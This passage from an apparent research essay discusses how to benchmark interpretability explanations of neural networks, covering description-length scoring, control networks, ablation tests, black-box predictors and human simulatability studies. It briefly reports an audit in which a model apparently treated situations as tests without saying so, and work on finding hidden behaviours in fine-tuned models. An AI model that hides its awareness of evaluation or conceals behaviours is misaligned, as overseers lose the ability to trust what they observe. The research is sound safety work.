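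The stopping rule sometimes allows a lookup table to count as an explanation. In the earlier example, a network memorised 1,000 coin flips. No explanation of that network can be much shorter than a list of the flips, and training needed about 1,000 bits of optimisation to fit them. According to ARC, a lookup table is good enough in such a case. A benchmark that banned every table would therefore reject the best available explanation of a network that had only memorised. If the answers had followed a simple rule that the network had learned, an explanation based on the rule would have a lower total than the table.

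### The choice of reference class

Every figure in these counts depends on a reference class, which is the set of networks that might have existed instead and how likely each was. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. The source of the circuit example concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved.

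A different class can change the total. Suppose nine gates in ten are normally OR. A pair of gates then has an 18% chance of being one AND and one OR, instead of 50%, so each of the seven pairs adds 2.5 bits instead of one. The final OR gate adds only 0.15 bits. The circuit is the same, but the complete explanation now takes about 32 bits instead of 23. If the class contained only circuits whose bottom half negates the top, the explanation would take a single bit, for the final gate.

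The ten-parameter network has the same problem. Counting a sign as one bit assumes that positive and negative were equally likely, and counting near-equality as 11 bits assumes that all ratios within a certain range were equally likely. Since the stopping rule depends on matching two totals, changing the class could make an explanation look complete or incomplete. Benchmark organisers would have to publish the class before seeing any entries, as they would with a language for measuring description length.

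### What a black-box predictor would pay

None of these works explains how to charge a trained black-box predictor, but their definitions suggest that if an explanation is charged for its free parameters, a predictor should be charged for its weights. For the toy network with 30 components, the black-box predictor's weights take up 80,000 bits. That charge may be too high, because many of those bits could be left over from the random starting values. If the predictor learned from 50,000 recorded ablations, training cannot have extracted more than the about 49,400 bits of information in their outcomes. The logical formula takes 19 bits to write down, but its entrant should also be charged for the checks that connect it to the network's weights.

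The charge might not exclude a black box when the network is large. A network with 25 million weights of 8 bits each can contain at most 200 million bits of optimisation. A predictor that was charged 80,000 bits and made few errors would be far below this limit, so an evaluator who used the limit in place of the unknown true figure would wrongly conclude that the predictor gives a full understanding. The predictor still fails ARC's definition because it does not deduce its forecasts from the network's structure, but an evaluator cannot detect this by counting bits.

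Charging for proof length penalizes black boxes much more heavily. A predictor fitted to past ablations comes with no guarantee about new ones. To prove a bound on its error without using the toy network's structure, a verifier would have to run all of the roughly one billion possible ablations. If someone first proved from the weights that 26 of the components never matter, checking the formula would take only 16 cases. Gross and colleagues note that their type of proof works for any formally definable measure of performance, which could include a forecast's error. But their published proofs concern ordinary inputs, and a benchmark could require such proofs only for networks small enough to make writing them feasible.

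## Choosing test interventions and control entries

The limits and penalties discussed so far apply to entries, but the organisers also choose the test interventions, and a poor choice can let a predictor with no explanation behind it score almost perfectly. They can check for this by scoring control entries, which are networks or predictors that contain no real explanation.

### Questions that a constant can answer

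Suppose each test ablation of the toy network switches off each component with probability 10% instead of 50%. The output is 0 only if A and B are both off or C and D are both off. Each pair is completely off with probability 1%, so the output is 1 with probability $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. Someone who knows nothing about the network and always answers "1" is right 98% of the time.

An attribution method that ablates one component at a time gives exactly the same answers, because all its scores for this network are zero. These forecasts would be perfect if the test included only single ablations.

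Only about 20 of 1,000 random ablations at the 10% rate make the output 0. The organisers can draw more of these, as Li and colleagues did for their patching questions. They can also collect all the forecasts first, then run the ablations on which the entries disagree. The logical formula and the constant disagree on 2% of ablations, and the constant is wrong on all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly suggests choosing the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about which explanation is right. The organisers still need a second, random set of ablations, because an entry's error on hand-picked questions doesn't show how often it is wrong in general.

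### Combinations missing from the records

A fitted predictor is weakest on combinations of ablations unlike any in its records. Suppose the organisers supply 50,000 recorded ablations of the toy network, all with at least one of A and B intact. The output in these records depends only on C and D, so a predictor fitted to them will forecast 1 whenever C or D is intact. Those forecasts will all be wrong if the test switches off both A and B. Someone who found the backup between A and B by studying the weights would get these cases right.

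This works only if entrants cannot make their own records. The organisers also have to know which combinations matter, and in a real network they usually don't. Tomaszewski solved the second problem by building artificial networks with a known structure. Each included three pairs that work as long as one member is intact and three pairs that work only when both are. The test for each network included at least one pair of each kind that the predictor had never observed.

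Another experiment on such networks shows how much the choice of questions matters. Two methods each made nine decisions per network, choosing each time which of six pairs would do the least damage if switched off. The score is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. One method used a learned predictor (boosted trees), and the other used the additive rule, which sums the effects of single ablations.

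| Kind of decision | Learned predictor | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Involving backup pairs | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Involving pairs that need both members | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Other pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All decisions | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The overall difference is too small to be statistically significant because it combines two large differences in opposite directions. The black-box predictor would look far better than the additive rule on a benchmark with many backup pairs, and far worse on one with few. Organisers who know which kind of interaction each question involves should therefore publish a separate score for each kind.

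### Different ablation rates

Organisers of a benchmark for a real network can change the ablation rate without knowing anything about the network's structure. In the toy network, a regression with products of two components, fitted at the 10% rate, comes very close to a simple rule: start at 1 and subtract 1 for each pair that is completely off. The rule is wrong only when all four components are off, where it gives −1 instead of 0. At the 10% rate this happens once in 10,000 ablations, so the rule would make no mistakes on a test of 1,000 about nine times out of ten. At a 50% rate it happens once in 16, so the rule would make about 62 mistakes, while the logical formula, which is right at every rate, would make none. A large neural network fitted to 50,000 ablations at the 10% rate could also be wrong when all four components are off, because it would see only about five such cases.

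Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on COAR. They fitted its scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier to ablations of 10% of the filters, then used them to predict the effects of larger ablations. The average correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

We can conclude little from this gentle decline. The change was small, from about 231 missing filters to 346, and without a black-box predictor on the same test, we can't tell whether COAR's decline was unusually gentle. The decline may have occurred because scores fitted at 10% transfer badly to 15%, or because additive scores of any kind fit worse at 15%. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to fit new scores at 15% and see whether they do better than 0.68.

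Even a correlation that doesn't fall can be uninformative. When each component of the toy network is off with probability $p$, the best additive scores explain

$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{2-p^2}$$

of the variance. That is 18% at the 10% rate and 26% at the 15% rate, so the correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.51. Scores fitted at 10% do just as well at 15% as scores fitted there, because A, B, C and D always have equal scores and correlation ignores their size. Yet at both rates the scores fail to show which components back each other up.

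Correlation can also hide errors that come from changing the ablation rate. When fitted at a 50% rate and tested at 10%, the additive attribution predicts 1.31 for the most common case, where all four components are intact. Its mean squared error is 0.077, almost four times the 0.020 from always predicting 1. Its correlation is still 0.43, the highest that any additive attribution can reach at the 10% rate. A benchmark that changes the ablation rate should therefore report squared error as well as correlation.

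Several moderate rates would be more informative than one extreme rate. A real classifier with half its filters missing may be so badly damaged that its outputs reveal little about how the intact classifier works.

### New kinds of intervention

The organisers can also ask about a kind of intervention that isn't in any of the records. For example, they could ask what the toy network would output if its last step joined the two pairs with "or" instead of "and". Someone with the logical formula can change one word and answer that the output is 1 as long as any of the four components is intact. A black-box predictor that takes a list of 30 ones and zeros can't be used here, because the list can't represent the change.

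To include such questions, the organisers need to publish a format that can describe every kind of intervention in the test. They should publish no outcomes for at least one kind, so that a black-box predictor cannot learn from them.

A smaller step is to change the ablation method. Shah and colleagues report that COAR can also estimate scores for other ablation methods. A harder test would be to estimate the scores with weights set to zero and then use them, without refitting, to predict the effect of replacing each component's output with an average.

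An explanation can be right about ablations but not cover patching, so a single average over all kinds of intervention would be hard to interpret. The organisers should report a separate score for each kind.

### Evidence from other fields

A network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did poorly on a new kind of question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that matched these predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.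 None was Newton's law, and three did not involve distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the result depends on how the network receives its data. They gave the network exact coordinates and varied how many past positions it could use. With only two, a linear probe could read the force from the network's internal values almost perfectly. With 100, the probe read the force less accurately but could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a test on orbits alone would have favoured the network that fits ellipses over the one that represents forces. The researchers speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.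 Reading the force with a probe also doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

A benchmark for neural networks should include the average outcome of past interventions as a control entry, as some similar benchmarks in biology do. In the biology benchmarks, researchers change the activity of one or two genes in a cell, and models predict how the activity of the other genes will respond. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared a new deep-learning model with an earlier one and two baselines, one of which assumed that nothing changes. Later studies used stronger baselines. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, and none beat the simple baselines. *Simple controls exceed best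 deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. One baseline in *Systema* is the average of all the altered cells, which for single genes gives the same prediction whichever gene the researchers change. Simple baselines of this kind did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. Researchers still dispute whether deep-learning models outperform simple baselines. Large pretrained models do better on some newer measures, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the question as open.

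Psychologists have tested a predictor by removing information from its input. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model of the same name to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the model's prompt contains everything that has happened in the session so far, so it might predict the next choice without using the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept choosing the answers from the original data. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), this study and another, which removed everything except the history of choices, covered only four experiments each, and neither could show whether Centaur relies on the prompt's content or only on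 its layout. The equivalent control in an intervention-prediction benchmark is to hide which components are off, since a predictor whose score does not fall was not using that information.

### Control networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running an explanation method on altered versions of the network or its data as well as on the originals. Several of these controls need no retraining and very little computation.

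| Control | What the evaluator changes | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | All the weights | The result does not depend on training |
| Partly random network | The weights of one block of layers | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Partly trained network | Uses a copy saved early in training | The result does not depend on abilities learned later |
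| Rotated activations | Mixes a layer's internal values by a random rotation | The result does not depend on individual neurons |
| Shuffled outcomes | Which outcome belongs to which intervention | The result does not depend on that link |

The right control depends on the claim. If an evaluator rotates a layer's activations and then refits a linear probe, the probe can undo the rotation. A high score after rotation is therefore no objection to a claim that the layer encodes some property, but it would be a serious problem for a claim about what particular neurons do.

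Scores on a random network also need careful interpretation when the task is to forecast ablations. Switching off part of a random network changes its output in a definite way, and COAR or a black-box predictor could learn to forecast the change. The forecasts could be correct, but a high score would show that the method can do well even when the network has learned nothing in training. The non-linear alignment maps that matched an algorithm to random language models raise the same doubt.

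Partly trained networks can be a stricter control than random ones. They already reflect simple patterns in the training data, so an explanation of an ability learned later in training has to score higher than those patterns alone would allow.

### Comparing a score with repeated random draws

One random network might score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore uses many of them in a standard statistical test:

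1. Run the explanation method on the trained network and record its score $T$.
2. Make $B$ control networks, each with newly drawn random weights.
3. Run the same method on each and record the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Count the control networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. It would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 control networks this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If just one control network ties with the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 control networks the smallest p-value is about 0.0099.

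A benchmark with many entries needs more control networks. If 50 worthless entries are each tested at a threshold of 0.05, two or three may pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of entries, which gives 0.001. An entry needs at least 999 control networks to reach that threshold.

Control networks can also require too much computation. Refitting a simple probe for each one takes little, but repeating COAR's 50,000 ablations for 20 control networks would add a million runs for each photograph.

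Comparing a trained network with random ones can completely change a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear probes to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from the internal values of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But their advantage over probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights was not statistically significant at any layer. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. A random network can pass on a lot of information already in its input words, so a probe that does better than guessing doesn't show that the trained network computed anything.

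A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's representations of the input words already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Benchmarks should publish the size of such an advantage along with the p-value, because even a very small advantage can be statistically significant.

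### Shuffled outcomes

Tomaszewski checked that a predictor had learned which intervention leads to which outcome by giving an otherwise identical predictor shuffled records as a control. These records matched the outcomes of the 56 recorded pairs to the wrong pairs but kept the correct outcomes for single ablations. With the shuffled records, the average error on new pairs rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740, and the rank correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The correct records gave the lower error in all 30 networks tested.

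The predictor that passed this control is a black box, so the control cannot distinguish an explanation from a fitted curve. Any black-box predictor that learns from its records should pass, because shuffling destroys the link it learns. The control can still expose a predictor that scores well only because its predictions fall within the typical range of outcomes, or because test answers have leaked into its input.

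The difference in error also overstates how much the pair records helped, because false records can be worse than none. In a related experiment, a version that learned only from single ablations had an error of 0.041. To measure what a set of records contributes, an evaluator should leave it out as well as shuffle it.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

The organisers should also test the scoring rule by damaging explanations and checking that their scores fall. Selbæk and Hammer did this with explanations made of one curve per feature. They either added increasing amounts of random noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's heights, which matched them to the wrong feature values. Under their own score, shuffling lowered the result for SHAP from 0.798 to −0.416. A negative score is worse than always forecasting the average.

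They then checked how often each of six scoring rules rated the original explanation above the damaged one. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives noise relative to the variation in each curve.

| Scoring rule | Noise half as large | Noise twice as large | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's score | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
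| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

The sparseness and complexity metrics usually gave the damaged explanation the better score. Both reward explanations that assign most of the importance to a few features, whether or not those are the right features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features by chance, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Benchmarks that reward short or sparse explanations without checking their forecasts could also give damaged explanations better scores.

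Infidelity compares the explanation with how the model responds to small changes in its input. It detected large amounts of noise but usually gave the shuffled curves the better score. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its dependence on the size of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

A rule can also pass these tests for the wrong reason. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so it penalises jagged curves. Turning every curve upside down would make the explanation wrong about the direction of every effect but leave its max-sensitivity unchanged. Evaluators should therefore test rules on explanations damaged in several different ways.

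The same method can test a set of interventions before anyone enters the benchmark. Swapping B and C in the correct formula for the toy network produces a formula that wrongly treats A and C as one backup pair and B and D as the other. The table shows how often three entries give the right answer.

| Test | Correct formula | Formula with B and C swapped | Always "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
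| Random ablations at 10% | 100% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Random ablations at 50% | 100% | 75% | 56% |

Single ablations cannot detect the damage. At the 10% rate, the damaged formula does worse than the constant, even though it includes the right four components. At 50%, it does better than the constant but clearly worse than the correct formula. Of these three tests, only the last ranks the entries by how much they get right.

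## Reading the scores: what a black-box win does and does not show

Suppose a benchmark uses informative interventions, its control entries score as badly as they should, and a black-box predictor still comes first. The win shows that the outcomes follow regularities a predictor can learn from past interventions. The ranking alone doesn't show what those regularities are, or whether the lower-ranked explanations are wrong or just incomplete.

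### Reporting a frontier instead of a ranking

A fuller report gives each entry's error, its length, the data it used and the computation it needs. The table gives these figures for the toy network with 30 components, which outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is intact and at least one of C and D is intact. Each test ablation switches off each component with probability one half, and the neural network predictor gets the output wrong for one ablation in a thousand.

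| Entry | Length in bits | Recorded ablations used | Runs of the toy network per forecast | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive attribution | 55 | 50,000 | 0 | 43% |
| Logical formula, read from the weights | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Neural network | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.4% |
| The toy network itself | All its weights | 0 | 1 | 0% |

An entry is on the frontier if no other entry is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. Here only the formula is on the frontier. If nobody had found the formula, the other three would all be on the frontier, because each has an advantage the others lack. Someone who wants a short account could then choose the additive attribution, and someone who wants accurate forecasts could choose the neural network.

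If an entry's length or amount of data can vary, the organisers should plot a curve for it instead of a single point. Li and colleagues trained a model to describe a language model's internal features and compared it with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description. The trained model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the baseline scored 58.5, so the trained model was doing more than looking up similar cases. It also needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the baseline, which a comparison at one data size would not reveal.

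Each error also needs a margin of uncertainty. An entry that makes no mistakes on 1,000 random ablations could still be wrong on up to about 0.3% of all such ablations, at 95% confidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends resampling the test questions to see how much a score varies, which takes little computation because the evaluator can reuse saved results. The paper also recommends reporting all the explanations that tie.

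### The black-box score as a ceiling

The best black-box score estimates how much anyone could predict without running the network. The gap between that score and an explanation's score measures structure that a learner can predict but nobody has yet explained. In the toy network, the gap between the additive attribution and a good black box is about 3/7 of the variance. This gap comes entirely from interactions, because the toy network has no noise and no other additive attribution does better.

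Researchers can then look for the source of the gap by adding terms to the explanation. If they add one term for the product of the states of A and B and another for the product of the states of C and D, the unexplained share falls from 3/7 to 1/7. The two backup pairs therefore account for two thirds of the gap. This search is harder in a real network because the 22,720 components of ResNet-50 form about 258 million pairs.

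The ceiling is too high if test outcomes have leaked into the black box's training data. In retraining benchmarks, evaluators can use noise to detect this. With five retrainings of Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, a perfect forecast scores only about 0.77. A black box that scored 0.85 on a large test would be predicting the noise, which it could do only with access to the outcomes. The organisers should also report the score of a fine-tuned copy of the network separately, because such a copy can partly rerun the computation being explained.

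A black box trained on too little data sets the ceiling too low. With only 32 observed subsets, one of Heidari and colleagues' flexible predictors did worse than the linear one, so the gap was negative even though there could have been interactions to find. Evaluators can double the number of records and check whether the black box improves. If it does, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

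Noise can also shrink the measured gap between an explanation and a black box. Suppose the explanation's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcomes, the black box's have 0.65, and noise limits any predictor to 0.77. Squaring the correlations, the explanation appears to account for 25% of the variance and the black box for 42%, a gap of 17 points. Dividing each correlation by the limit before squaring gives 42% and 71% of the predictable variance, a gap of 29 points.

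The small part of a network's behavior that an imitation misses can still contain the structure that matters most. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The imitation explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the real costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variance in the real costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs explained 78%. The network's advantage over a linear model must have been in the 8% that the imitation missed.

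### When accurate prediction is enough

Researchers disagree about how much the remaining gap matters. One view is that people who want to edit, debug or monitor a network need correct forecasts but don't need to know where they come from. Li and colleagues call trained explainers a scalable complement to existing interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, their models could answer new questions in words without a new experiment.

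Some large laboratories have also moved towards tools with immediate uses. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

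*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a target model's internal values in words, and another tries to reconstruct the values from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, without explicitly rewarding readable or true descriptions. The tool was still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Independent methods corroborated the findings.

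Lindsey warns that tools for translating internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A good test score is evidence of reliability only for questions like those in the test. Suppose an engineer wants to know which two components of the toy network would break it if they failed together. The neural network trained on 50,000 ablation records can forecast the result for all 435 pairs in moments. But those ablations typically switched off about 15 components, and there is only about a 2% chance that any of them switched off two or fewer. The neural network's score on ablations like those it was trained on therefore gives the engineer little reason to trust the 435 forecasts.

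Trained predictors also need examples of what they are supposed to predict. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where there may be no labelled examples because nobody knows what to look for.

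If prediction is enough, a benchmark should accept any predictor within the computing limit, test it on the interventions its users will perform, and score rare but serious failures separately. We would have evidence that prediction is not enough if a black box won such a benchmark but led engineers to choose worse edits than an explanation that predicted less accurately.

### Understanding as compression

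Many researchers would add that a predictor must be simple to count as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding is closely linked to compression, and that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. The toy network has about a billion possible ablations, so a table of their outcomes takes about a billion bits. The formula replaces the table with 19 bits that a person can remember and apply.

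The neural network also compresses the table, to 80,000 bits, but it is still about 4,000 times longer than it needs to be. We know this only because someone has found the formula. For a real network, nobody knows the length of the shortest accurate description, so a large black box might be close to that length.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss a test that needs no shorter rival. The physicist David Deutsch argued that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily modify them to fit contradictory evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

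$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data $x$, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. At a local maximum, no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. In the toy formula, replacing A with an irrelevant component makes some forecasts wrong without making the formula any shorter. In the neural network, there are probably some weights that an editor could delete without changing any forecast, which would leave a shorter network that is just as accurate.

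But an entrant could delete such weights before submitting the network. After enough pruning, no small edit would improve it, though people still couldn't read it. The test therefore detects unnecessary length, which is only one of the faults of a black box.

A benchmark should therefore limit the length of entries in bits, or set a minimum accuracy and choose the shortest entry that reaches it. Organisers could test whether simplicity has the benefits its supporters expect by comparing equally accurate entries of different lengths. If the shorter ones were no better at answering kinds of question absent from the records, the case for penalising length would be much weaker.

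### When short explanations are unreadable or conflict

A short program can be impossible to understand. Suppose a standard random number generator, started from the value 7, produced a network's million weights. A short program can regenerate the weights and run the network, so it predicts every output perfectly, but nobody can tell from reading it what the network will do with a particular input. A limit on computing time would exclude this program, which is short enough to pass a limit on length.

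The example also shows that simplicity can be measured in several ways. Besides the number of parts and bits, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the length of the shortest program that can generate an explanation. The random network is simple by this third measure but complex by the other two, because it has a million weights of 8 bits each. Description lengths also depend on the coding language, so two people who count bits may still disagree.

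Equally short explanations can also contradict each other. The toy formula with B and C swapped is also 19 bits long and correctly predicts every one-at-a-time ablation, so a benchmark that used only those ablations and chose the shortest accurate entry could not distinguish it from the correct formula. Real networks have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits even in tiny ones.

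Those who favour simple explanations can reply that the benchmark asks the wrong questions, since ablating both A and B is enough to distinguish the two formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this reply by distinguishing two causes of ties. Many predictors may fit the same observations, and then it helps to restrict the admissible explanations, as a preference for short ones does. The network may also contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. A preference for short explanations does not address this second cause, and evaluators need more informative interventions instead.

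To address this criticism, benchmark organizers should publish every explanation that ties for first place, then run new interventions for which their predictions differ. They should also limit each explanation's computing time, not just its length. The criticism would be much weaker if researchers tested many networks with known mechanisms and found that, in any reasonable coding language, the shortest accurate explanation was nearly always the true one.

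### Matching the network's intermediate steps

Two explanations can tie even on a test that includes every possible ablation. The toy formula, "(A or B) and (C or D)", gives the same answer as "(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D)" for all of the roughly one billion ablations, but the two describe different computations. The first checks two backup pairs and combines the results, while the second tests whether any of four combinations works.

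Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that both formulas have behavioural faithfulness, because their outputs match the network's. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps to match. Under their definition, as quoted by Gauderis and colleagues, an explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's, for inputs from a stated distribution. At most one of the two formulas can describe the toy network's steps.

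An evaluator can tell the two mechanisms apart by intervening on internal values while all the components are intact. If the network first computes "A or B", setting that value to 0 should change the output to 0. If it instead has four detectors, one for each working combination, setting one of them to 0 should leave the output at 1. The black-box predictor fitted to ablations can't predict either result, because its input specifies only which components are off.

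Geng and colleagues also found misleading faithfulness scores in ten small networks with known mechanisms, where some altered circuits scored higher than the true circuit despite reproducing fewer of the network's answers. They attribute such errors partly to ablation, which feeds unusual values into the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it handles those values well. The researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, and the better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. Comparing intermediate values might avoid such errors, but their results don't test this because they also judged circuit quality by the circuits' answers.

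Requiring explanatory faithfulness doesn't by itself exclude black boxes. An exact copy of the network matches every intermediate value, and so does a large model trained to reproduce each layer closely enough, so the requirement also needs a limit on the explanation's length or form. The evaluator also needs a map between the explanation's steps and the network's internal values, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Layers may not be the right units for comparison. Gauderis and colleagues compare functional parts instead, because the same computation can take one layer or several.

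A benchmark based on this view would require entrants to name their intermediate steps before the test. It would also restrict the map and score interventions on those steps separately from the final output. It should run the same procedure on random networks as well. If entries that matched the steps predicted the effects of new kinds of intervention no better than entries that matched only the outputs, there would be little practical reason to require entries to match the steps.

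### Testing whether people can use an explanation

Another approach is to give people an explanation and test whether it helps them predict the network's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to an intervention benchmark, though it changes the input instead of the network.

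Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants made a prediction after seeing GPT-4's answer to a related question, then predicted again after seeing its explanation of that answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance with about 700 questions, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

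*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct explanations help people more. The study showed 200 participants graphs of values over time, with highlights meant to mark the part that a simulated classifier had used. The highlights overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Each participant practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more.

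Participants were less accurate when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A benchmark could therefore detect differences between explanations that make no noticeable difference to the people who use them. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than guessing.

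Some participants predicted the classifier's outputs accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. People, like black-box predictors, can therefore get the right answers without a correct account of the rule. A test with human readers should include stating the rule as well as making predictions.

Because studies with people are expensive, many researchers use language models as readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate reader for each type of explanation and measures how much more accurate it is than a reader that had no explanations. It relies on earlier evidence that such scores agree with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses. The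 benefit also depended on the reader, with explanations improving a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can often predict a text classifier's labels well without using the explanation. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models scored over 70% with only a task description and the class names, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

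Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. For a classifier that identifies people's professions, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Professor" and "Faculty". Readers scored 71.2% with both.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a control that revealed which class each label stood for. It beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a control, using several language models as readers, and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. The models they used as readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better.

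Readers may also remember the answer from published research. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that when language models explain well-known circuits, they may recall the published roles of the components instead of working them out. A benchmark that uses language models as readers should therefore test them on new networks.

The argument for testing usability is that an explanation doesn't help anyone understand a network if nobody can use it. The main objection is that people can follow only a few interacting parts at once, so the test would reject accurate explanations of large networks even when a program could use them. If programs regularly answered new kinds of question using explanations that people could not use, that would count against making human readers the standard.

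The studies above tested predictions for new or altered inputs, not for ablations. An equivalent test for the toy network would give some readers the correct formula, some the formula with B and C swapped, and some a blank page. A reader who applies the swapped formula correctly will correctly predict the results of 75% of random ablations at the 50% rate. If readers with the swapped formula do much better than that, they must be using something other than the formula.
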